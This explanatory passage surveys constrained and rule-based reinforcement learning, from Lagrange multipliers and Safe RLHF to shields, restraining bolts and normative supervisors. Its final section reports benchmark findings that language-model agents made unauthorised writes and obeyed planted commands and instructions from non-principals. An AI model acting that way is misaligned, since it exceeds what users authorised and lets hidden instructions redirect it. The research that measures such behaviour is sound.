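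$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

This update moves λ toward the value that minimizes the maximum of L. A policy within the limit has J_C ≤ d, so its L is at least as high as its return. For any λ, the maximum of L is therefore at least as high as the best return possible within the limit. In the hospital, the maximum is 6 − 0.5λ when λ is below 4, because the ward route is then best, and 2 + 0.5λ when λ is above 4. It is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 4, the return of the best mix. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proof that the lowest maximum of L equals the best return within the limit in constrained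 MDPs generally.

### When no fixed price is right

Even the right penalty does not always produce the right policy. With a penalty of 4, the ward route and the detour both return 2, so every mixture of them also returns 2, including a policy that wakes the ward every night. With any lower penalty the robot always takes the ward route, and with any higher one it never does. No fixed penalty makes using the ward route half the time the only optimal policy.

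Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with three rooms. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third room that connects them. The agent can do this by tossing a coin at every step to choose between its two available moves. But if the designer rewards time in each room with fixed weights, the agent either stays in one required room forever or avoids at least one of them, unless the weights are exactly equal, in which case every policy earns the same reward.

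As a result, the multiplier may never settle. Suppose that in the hospital example it is 3.9 and the step size is 0.4. The robot goes through the ward, the cost is 0.5 above the limit, and the multiplier rises to 4.1. The robot then takes the detour, the cost is 0.5 below the limit, and the multiplier drops to 3.9. The limit holds on average over training, but if the hospital stops training and installs the latest version, it gets a robot that either always wakes the ward or never does.

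Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by training a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, then continuing to update the multiplier while the agent works. The multiplier then records how far the agent has exceeded or undershot its limit. They prove that the long-run average meets every limit with probability one, provided that some policy can meet the limits with some margin and the environment gives unbiased estimates of each policy's performance. In a simulation with four areas to monitor, all 100 runs met their targets over 200,000 steps. A hospital robot run this way would alternate between the ward and the detour indefinitely.

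### Is "ethical on average" ethical?

That robot meets its limit but wakes a whole ward every other night. A patient who was there on a bad night gains nothing from someone else's good night, which is Nozick's point about separate persons. An average is adequate for other limits, such as one on electricity use, because the hospital has no reason to care which nights the robot uses more.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that the difference comes down to where the designer takes the average. Let G be the pair of totals for one episode, its task return and its violations, and let u be a utility function that turns the pair into one number. There are two ways to score a policy:

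$$V_{\text{SER}}=u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)\qquad\qquad V_{\text{ESR}}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

The first, scalarised expected returns, averages the returns across episodes and then applies the utility. The second, expected scalarised returns, applies the utility to each episode's returns and then averages the results. The two are equal if the utility is a weighted sum, but they can differ if it has a threshold. Suppose the utility equals the task return when there is at most half a waking, and 0 otherwise.

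| Policy | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ward | 0 | 0 |
| Ward every second job | 4 | 1 |
| Always the detour | 2 | 2 |

Alternating scores higher when utility is calculated from the average outcome, because good nights offset bad ones. If utility is instead calculated for each job and then averaged, the detour scores higher, because a job that wakes the ward has zero utility regardless of how other jobs go.

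When a limit applies to each episode separately, deciding what counts as an episode is an ethical choice. A limit of one waking per episode allows a patient who stays a week to be woken seven times if an episode is one night, but only once if it is the whole stay.

Singh and colleagues use a smooth version of a thresholded lexical utility. Such a utility gives ethics priority up to a stated tolerance and lets the task decide among the episodes that stay within it:

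$$u=\sigma\big(12\,(\tau-v)\big)\,R-\rho\,v$$

R is the task return, v is the number of violations, τ is the tolerance and ρ is the penalty for each violation. The function σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below. For a budget of one violation, τ is set to 1.5 and ρ to 1. An episode with a return of 34 then has a utility of 34 with no violations, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. The first violation lowers the utility by only about 1.1, but the second cancels almost all of the return. An agent that goes over budget by accident therefore has almost nothing left to gain from finishing the task, which could be a problem if the task is delivering medicine.

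To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues reward each step with the change in the utility of the episode so far, so the rewards add up to the utility of the complete episode. The agent also receives its running totals as input, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left.

### Four methods in a survival game

Singh and colleagues compared this approach with three others in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores. They defined three dilemmas in which misbehaviour was supposed to benefit the agent. In No Killing, each harmless creature killed is a violation, although the agent can farm plants for food instead. In Sustainability, every unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation. In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation.

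One group of agents trained with a penalty of 10 per violation, and for some agents, episodes also ended after the first or fourth violation. A second group trained on weighted sums, with five different weights. A third used a Lagrange multiplier, with limits on the average number of violations ranging from 0.5 to 4. The last group used the per-episode utility. Singh and colleagues trained agents three times in each setting, with different random seeds, then scored every agent in the same environment without penalties, counting all violations.

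An agent trained only on the game's reward earned a return of about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero reduced the return by 5.2 to 6.2 points, or about 16%, under every method. The four methods were indistinguishable in how they traded average return against average violations. This is expected mathematically, because well-chosen weights can already reach the best trade-offs between two such averages.

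Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar returns on No Killing, using about 2,400 episodes for each. The methods differed in how they spread violations across episodes.

| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
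| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent kept to its budget almost perfectly, and its return was no lower than the Lagrangian agent's. Singh and colleagues also gave a weighted-sum agent the same running totals as an input, but its tail still resembled those of other weighted agents. The improvement therefore came from the objective, not the additional information.

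The weighted agent's figure of 2.20 overstates the difference between methods. That agent had a higher return because its weight was lenient, and overall it killed at nearly twice the rate of the per-episode agent. A weighted agent with a return of 32.9 averaged only 1.18 killings in its worst tenth. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer and shows a real but small gap of about nine episodes in a thousand. The per-episode agent still killed something in roughly half of its episodes, because its budget allowed it to. An agent trained with a budget of zero almost never killed and had a return of 30.9.

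On Sustainability the gap was much larger. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent 3.73, at a similar return. This was a weaker test, though, because the penalty for using the budget roughly equaled the value of the extra wood, so the agent had little reason to use the budget. One training run also collapsed.

The Proportional Force dilemma tested almost nothing, because the constraint never had any effect. Even the agent without ethical training attacked distant creatures on only about 14 steps in a million. The dilemma's definition of a violation is also doubtful, since a distant archer may be shooting at the agent. The detector measures distance but not threat, so an agent with a perfect record could still have failed to defend itself when doing so was legitimate.

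The same dilemma exposed a risk in learning a utility from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a second version of the utility on pairs of episodes that their rule had ranked. In the Proportional Force data, no episode had more than one violation. The learned utility then scored episodes with three violations higher than episodes with one when returns were high, and agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming safer.

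All these results come from one game and three seeds. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives some broader evidence from simulated robots that navigate among hazards or learn to walk. It also finds policies that meet an average limit while a small fraction of episodes go far over it. It tests four kinds of constraint, and how well each controls these bad episodes differs between navigation and locomotion, so the Craftax ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

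### Budgets the system can never exceed

A designer can also rule out exceeding the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues (2022) that adds the remaining budget to the state and gives a reward of minus infinity if the budget is exceeded. A robot with a budget of one waking per night would have a record of whether it had used that waking, and would act more carefully once it had.

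With a budget of zero, though, the squeaky door would again stop all deliveries. The method therefore suits settings where the agent can reliably avoid the harm, such as a robot arm that must stay inside a marked area. Singh and colleagues did not test it but name it as a comparison for future work.

### Separate scores for help and harm

A similar conflict arises when a user asks a language model for something dangerous. A full answer is helpful but harmful, and a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's overall preferences, so each person who compares two answers has to decide how much harm to accept for a more helpful answer.

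In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The workers agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

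Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier during training. Over three rounds, the share of answers to their own test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. They also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced the two aims as well. Part of the improvement probably came from new data, since researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

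RLHF also penalises a model for moving too far from the version it started as, and in theory this removes the problem of ties. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for a fixed multiplier:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

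Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_ref is the starting model, r and c are the reward and cost scores, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. The probabilities now change gradually with λ instead of jumping. If the hospital robot initially used the ward on 10% of jobs and β were 1, a multiplier λ of about 1.8 would make it use each route half the time.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost never rises as the multiplier increases, so a simple search over a small set of prompts can find the right multiplier. They use that multiplier to choose among a model's answers without retraining the model. The result depends on the search prompts resembling those real users will send.

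The formula assumes that training can reach any set of probabilities, which is not true of a large neural network. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that ordinary multiplier updates may still circle the solution and be right only on average, which is a problem because developers release the last version. Their method predicts the next change in both the model and the multiplier and corrects for it. They prove that the last version then ends up near the best one, with an error that depends on the network's limits and the accuracy of its training estimates.

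### Replacing the average limit

A limit on average cost is weaker for language models than for the hospital robot. The robot's quiet nights have a cost of 0, never less. A very harmless answer from a language model has a negative cost, which can cancel out the positive cost of a harmful answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, and the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

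Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as 0 before averaging. The same two answers now average 2.5, and the average can reach zero only if no answer is unsafe. They tested both approaches on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer, while training with the new rule reduced the number of unsafe answers but did not eliminate them. Training with the new rule therefore moves a model towards the per-answer limit but does not guarantee that the model will meet it.

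Another weakness is that developers can only estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train with a stricter limit and then test the model on held-out prompts. The model passes only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its average cost is within the original limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

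Suppose the limit is 0 and the measured average cost is −0.2, with a standard deviation of 2 across answers. With 100 test answers, the upper 90% confidence bound on the average is about 0.06, which is above the limit, so the model fails. With 4,000 answers the bound is about −0.16 and the model passes. Under this rule, a model whose true average exceeds the limit has at most a 10% chance of passing.

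In 30 trials at that confidence level, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. In a separate comparison with one trial per limit, it met all five limits tested, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee requires the estimated average to follow a normal distribution, which is a reasonable assumption for large samples. It also requires users' prompts to resemble the test prompts, which is harder to defend when some users look for prompts that get around the safety training. The guarantee covers only the average, so a model that gives a few terrible answers can still pass.

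*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses those few answers by comparing the full distribution of the trained model's harm scores with the starting model's. Ideally, the trained model's scores are lower at every point in the distribution, so that its worst 1% of answers are less harmful than the starting model's worst 1%, and likewise for every other share. Developers can weight the comparison toward the worst answers.

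The cost model itself classified 97% of answers as safe for the tail-focused version, which counts only the worst part of the range, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The tail-focused version's average cost was slightly higher, so it gave up some average safety for better worst cases. An equal weighting brought no clear gain. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, another language model rated the tail-focused version's answers better 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's better 25% of the time, with the rest tied. Some other weightings did a little better. The training rule is looser than the ideal because it requires a large enough total improvement but allows results to get worse at some points of the range.

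### What the learned cost leaves out

All of these limits apply to the cost model's score. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the hard budget of Sootla and colleagues to text generation, with the aim of keeping a model within it with probability one. Even then, an answer within budget can do serious harm if the cost model fails to detect it. In Safe RLHF, the final round's cost model matched people's safety labels about 86% of the time.

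Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found a pattern in some of the cost model's errors. It gave an unsafe rating to an answer telling a novelist that a character cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. It gave the same rating to a refusal to help someone get into government databases, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Limiting this cost would make a language model less likely to explain its refusals.

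Pandit and colleagues blame part of the problem on training by comparison. Five answers to one prompt yield ten pairs but only five safety labels. Even if all five answers are safe, each pair raises the cost of the slightly less safe answer, and together the pairs can raise a harmless answer's cost enough to class it as unsafe. They trained a cost model on safety labels alone and report that it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit. Because the limit is on the average, their method also lets safe answers make up for unsafe ones.

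Pandit and colleagues' labels also don't account for the user's purpose, which they leave to later work. They mark any answer that could assist a malicious user as unsafe, so telling someone which common medicines are lethal in combination would incur the same cost whether a nurse or a poisoner had asked.

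## Stating constraints as logical rules

A written rule can include circumstances that Pandit and colleagues' safety labels leave out. The hospital might tell its robot, "Do not enter the ward at night; if you must, warn the nurse first." A new porter would understand this at once, but a designer has to translate it into a form a program can check at every step.

### From a sentence to an automaton

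The designer starts by listing the facts the rule depends on. Here they are *night*, *enter* (the robot goes through the ward door on this step) and *warn* (the robot sends the nurse a warning on this step). A labelling function marks which of these are true at each step, perhaps using a clock, a map and a message log.

Linear temporal logic combines such facts using "and" (∧), "or", "not" (¬) and a few operators for time. G means "always", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step", and A U B means that A holds at every step until B does. The hospital's sentence contains two duties, a ban and a duty to warn, and the designer can write a formula for violating each:

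$$\text{ban: }\ \mathsf{F}(\textit{night}\wedge\textit{enter})\qquad\qquad \text{warning duty: }\ \neg\textit{warn}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\textit{night}\wedge\textit{enter})$$

The robot violates the ban if it ever enters at night. It violates the warning duty if it enters at night without having sent a warning on an earlier step.

Standard algorithms turn each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the facts step by step and tracks how far a violation has progressed. For this rule, one two-state automaton can cover both duties.

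| Current state | Event | Next state | Duties violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | Robot warns the nurse | Warned | None |
| Not warned | Robot enters at night | Not warned | Ban and warning duty |
| Warned | Robot enters at night | Not warned | Ban |
| Either | Anything else | No change | None |

The sentence leaves open how many entries each warning covers, and the third row limits it to one. Under the formula alone, a single warning would cover every later entry in the episode.

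The designer then adds the automaton's state to the robot's state. This gives the reward a memory, so it can depend on earlier steps as well as the current one, and ordinary training methods still work. A program can use the automaton to block actions that would cause a violation, or to change the reward when a violation occurs.

These formulas describe which runs break a rule, but they don't state that anything is obligatory. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no formula of temporal logic can express an obligation directly. Suppose a formula A meant "the robot is obliged to stay out", and runs satisfied a formula exactly when they complied with it. Then ¬A would mean that the robot is allowed in. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy ¬A. A run in which the robot stays out would then satisfy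 both A and ¬A, which is impossible.

### Duties that apply once a duty is broken

Philosophers call the duty to warn a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only when the robot breaks another duty. Suppose the detour is closed, the robot has an urgent delivery worth 50, and sending a warning takes one step. The table compares a single penalty of 10 for any violation of the rule with separate penalties of 10 for entering and 5 for failing to warn.

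| Choice | No penalty | Single penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter without warning | 46 | 36 | 31 |
| Warn, then enter | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the single penalty, the robot has already lost the 10 points by entering, so it skips the warning to save a step. A program that blocks the door at night does no better, because the robot then leaves urgent medicine undelivered. Separate penalties produce the behaviour the hospital asked for. They also make the robot refuse a routine delivery while the detour is closed, and take the detour when it is open.

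However, the 10-point penalty, rather than any part of the automaton, represents the words "if you must" by setting how much a delivery has to be worth before the robot goes in.

Combining the two duties in one formula fails in a different way. If the formula requires the robot to obey both, the warning duty adds nothing, because a robot that never enters at night never needs to warn. If entering with a warning also satisfies the formula, it no longer prohibits entry, and the robot will warn the nurse and cross the ward every night for a return of 5. Neufeld and colleagues prove both results for a broad class of such pairs. They illustrate the second with a well-known puzzle in which the rule "if you kill, you ought to kill gently" should not make gentle murder acceptable.

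They also tried both readings in a game where a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The merchant should avoid areas with bandits, but if attacked should hand over its goods instead of fighting. The strict formula trapped the merchant at home, because the only way out led past bandits. The lenient formula let the merchant go through both dangerous areas, one of which it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues worked out these paths by hand instead of training agents under the formulas, but the logical problem would be the same for a trained agent.

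### Shields that block actions in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the automaton to build a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. Building the shield also requires an abstraction, a simplified model that allows for everything the real environment might do. An algorithm treats the situation as a game in which the environment can make any move the abstraction permits, and it finds the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

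One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water can flow in at 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. To prevent an overflow, the shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres. Similarly, if the hospital banned the robot from *being* in the ward after 10 p.m. and crossing took two minutes, a shield would stop it from entering after 9:58.

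Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never violates the rule, even early in training when it tries actions more or less at random. No penalty can guarantee this. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. They tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents broke none of the rules, and in most tests they learned faster.

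Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If the abstraction leaves out porters who push a stalled robot through the nearest door, the robot can end up in the ward at night despite the shield. A shield that enforces only the ban does not specify what the robot should do once it is inside.

### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, changes the agent's reward instead of blocking its actions. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), the agent receives extra reward when its run satisfies a temporal formula. The bolt needs its own detectors but no model of how the world behaves. In one example, a robot serves drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors. The bolt has access to the guests' ages, while the robot receives only its usual inputs and the state of the automaton that tracks the formula.

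This lets designers add a rule to a system that was not built to follow it, but the guarantee is weaker than a shield's. As with an ordinary penalty, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the rule. The size of the automaton can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Rewarding compliance has an unexpected drawback, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in the merchant game in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. A run satisfies a conditional rule whenever its condition is absent, so the agent earns the extra reward on every step where nothing relevant happens. In a small version of the game, no reward could meet both of the conditions it had to. It had to be above about 103 per step to stop the merchant cutting down a forbidden tree, but below about 60 to stop the merchant staying among the bandits to keep collecting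 it. A hospital robot that earned 2 points for each compliant step and lost 1 point for every step would likewise have a reason to linger in the corridor.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore set a separate penalty for violating each duty. For their merchant, the penalty was 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods, and it avoided the other. The automaton had to reset after each violation. Otherwise the merchant would have entered the second area too, because doing so would have added no penalty.

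The same method handles permissions by adding back a penalty when an exception applies, and it handles deadlines such as reaching the market by sunset. But Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error. They suggest calculating the penalties with the methods of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which would again require a known environment.

### A supervisor that reasons about norms

The *normative supervisor* uses deontic logic, a family of logics for obligation, permission and prohibition. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, uses a version with defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception applies. The hospital could write "normally, do not enter the ward at night" alongside a stronger rule, "if a patient's alarm sounds, go in". Other rules state that one thing counts as another. In *Reinforcement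 Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) gives the example that turning right counts as proceeding, so a ban on proceeding at a red light also covers right turns unless another rule permits them.

At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation into facts, and a theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid. The trained policy then chooses among the rest. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it violates, and passes the best to the policy. The method requires a labelling function but no model of what will happen next.

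Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, with 100 games per test. The norms forbade eating ghosts, which Pac-Man can do only while they are frightened.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| May eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| May eat orange ghosts only | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
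| Orange only, with added rules | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor logs every violation, and Neufeld and colleagues could see from the logs why Pac-Man still occasionally ate a blue ghost. Sometimes the ghost cornered him. At other times he reached a ghost and the pellet that frightens ghosts in the same move, so the ghost was not yet frightened when the supervisor checked the rules. They added rules to keep him away from the places where this happened, which stopped the violations but lowered his score somewhat. They did not have to retrain the policy.

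However, a filter that considers one step at a time cannot plan a compliant route. In a smaller version of the game, Neufeld found that adding the supervisor as a filter to an ordinary agent reduced ghosts eaten from 0.851 per game to zero, but also reduced wins from 68.5% to 46.6%. An agent trained with the supervisor's verdicts as penalties, but without the filter, ate 0.142 ghosts per game. An agent with both won 86.3% of its games and ate a ghost about once in a thousand games. This combination seems the most sensible design so far, because the agent learns to plan around the rules and the filter catches most of the remaining violations. However, Neufeld's training penalty is the same for every violation, so the hospital robot could not learn from it to warn before entering.

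### Probabilities and reasons

A rule that the robot must always avoid waking patients would exclude the detour, because the squeaky door there wakes a patient on one trip in a thousand. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic that includes probabilities, so the hospital could require that "with probability at least 0.99, the robot wakes nobody". Their algorithm improves the policy step by step while checking that it still satisfies the rule.

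Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. This removes a weakness of the average limits described earlier, because the robot cannot use up the remaining 0.9% by randomly choosing to cross the ward. The method needs the full MDP, including the transition probabilities. It guarantees only a local optimum, so a better compliant policy may exist. They illustrate it on small example problems and leave conflicts between norms for later work.

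The bridge robot that Dargasz compared with ethical embedding starts with no moral rules and learns them from corrections. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it when it has ignored a reason to act. If the robot is corrected for passing a drowning person, it adds the rule that someone in the water is a reason for a rescue. If two duties conflict, it learns from the judge's feedback which takes priority. A shield can then enforce prohibitions, such as not pushing people off the bridge, while a separately trained neural network carries out rescues.

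The design needs reliable detection of the relevant facts, and how well it fulfils a duty to rescue depends on how well the network has learned. Its rules can carry over to a new map even if the network has to be retrained. But the judge can correct only failures that someone sees, and in Dargasz's experiments another program acted as the judge. She also lists as a limitation that the design does not account for consequences and their probabilities, which is consistent with the bridge results described earlier.

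### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained agents respect norms in a stated order of priority. Its benchmark has 98 small environments based on the trolley problem. One offers the same three choices as Ecoffet and Lehman's example, but with three people on the side track.

A "morality chain" ranks the norms, and the score is a weighted average of how well the agent follows each one. The weights make a 1% improvement on any norm outweigh everything ranked below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. The scores for the three choices are as follows.

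| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

In the first ranking, letting five people die instead of three lowers the score by only 0.002. A high score can therefore include a very poor result on a lower-ranked norm, which is a reason to read the separate scores that Rosen and colleagues also report.

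They published overall scores for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. An agent trained on the task reward alone did worse than one acting at random in 12 of them, and an agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier did worse than random in 13. An agent trained on the task reward minus the moral cost did best in all 14, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996.

This is a good result for ordinary penalties, but the winning agent's penalty used the same priority weights as the score. The benchmark therefore tests how well algorithms learn a ranking that someone has already turned into numbers. It did not include shields, restraining bolts or the normative supervisor. The moral cost counts most kinds of violation only once per episode, so an agent that has pushed one person gets no further penalty for pushing another. Neufeld and colleagues reset their automaton to avoid this. The ranking also has to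 be strict, and Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally important.

### What the rules leave out

A logical rule works only if the system can detect the conditions it names, which is easy in games. In the Seaquest test, Alshiekh and colleagues' agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The hospital robot can log that it sent a warning, but the nurse may be in another room. If *warn* means "the message was sent", the robot complies even when nobody reads the message. Harm is much harder to detect than a sent message, and a classifier trained to recognise it would reintroduce the errors of learned cost models.

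The translation can also change what a rule covers. In one version of the merchant game, Neufeld and colleagues represented "cutting down a tree" as moving from a place with a tree to a place with wood. The resulting formula could also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood already lay. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which rebuilds the Pac-Man supervisor with a different reasoning program, adds a rule against standing still when a ghost could run into Pac-Man and get eaten, a case that a ban on moving into ghosts would miss.

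Defeasible logic was designed to handle priorities and exceptions, so it can resolve many conflicts between norms. It is harder to determine whether the system caused the conflict. Neufeld notes that a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty for breaking the speed limit. But a rule that lets the hospital robot cross the ward for urgent deliveries would also excuse it if it had waited in the pharmacy until the delivery became urgent. Neufeld leaves open how to distinguish the two kinds of case.

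The best argument for logical rules is that people can read them. A nurse could read the automaton for the ward rule and object that a warning should last ten minutes, but nobody could find that mistake in the weights of a neural network. Being able to read the rules helps less with values that nobody wrote down. If no rule mentions patients' privacy, the supervisor's log will contain no privacy violations, however many records the robot reads. Adding rules to close such gaps also takes more computation. The algorithm that Neufeld and colleagues use to turn norms into temporal formulas checks every combination of the listed facts, so each new fact doubles the work, and 30 facts give more than a billion combinations.

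## Penalising changes nobody asked for

A logical rule protects only what it mentions. The hospital could instead give its robot a general instruction to deliver the medicines and change nothing else. Software engineers split a specification like this into two parts. The postcondition is what must be true when the job is done, which here means the medicines are at the nurses' station. The frame condition is that everything else stays as it was. A robot that wakes patients by delivering through the ward meets the postcondition but breaks the frame condition, even if nobody at the hospital thought about sleep.

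A frame condition requires a system to avoid side effects, meaning changes its task did not call for, so it could protect omitted values without anyone listing them. No robot can obey it literally, because every delivery also drains a battery and wears down a floor, so somebody has to decide which changes count. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a full account of an action has to cover everything the action leaves unchanged. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that avoiding side effects poses the same challenge.

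Most rewards avoid the difficulty by checking only the postcondition.

### Extra changes in finished work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks in which a language-model agent works with email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task lists the writes (changes to stored data) that the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether they fulfilled the request, and flags any write that is not on the list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault, and the ticket system contains an open ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models tested replied to the client and also commented on the ticket.

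| Model | Requests fulfilled | Runs with an unauthorised write |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
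| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

Overall, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised write, as did 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. A developer who compared DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 by success rate alone would think them equal, although one made unauthorised writes three times as often as the other.

The 12.8% figure combines two kinds of task. In 45 of the tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so any write is a violation. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as successful. The models wrote something without asking in 38.8% of these runs, although they had been instructed to ask. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write. The 4.1% figure is a better estimate of how often these agents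 complete a clear request but also make changes nobody asked for.

People can also disagree about what a user has authorised. Three people judged 106 of the writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, which matched the program's verdict in 72 cases, and no clear majority on the other 28. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

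Newer models still have this problem. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They planted up to four hazards around each task: text suggesting a change in an app the task did not need; a write that failed without showing whether it had gone through, so retrying might repeat the action; instructions from people who had not set the task; and commands hidden in records. With all four present, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Much of that drop comes from agents obeying the wrong person, so it does not measure how often agents make unrequested changes in ordinary work.

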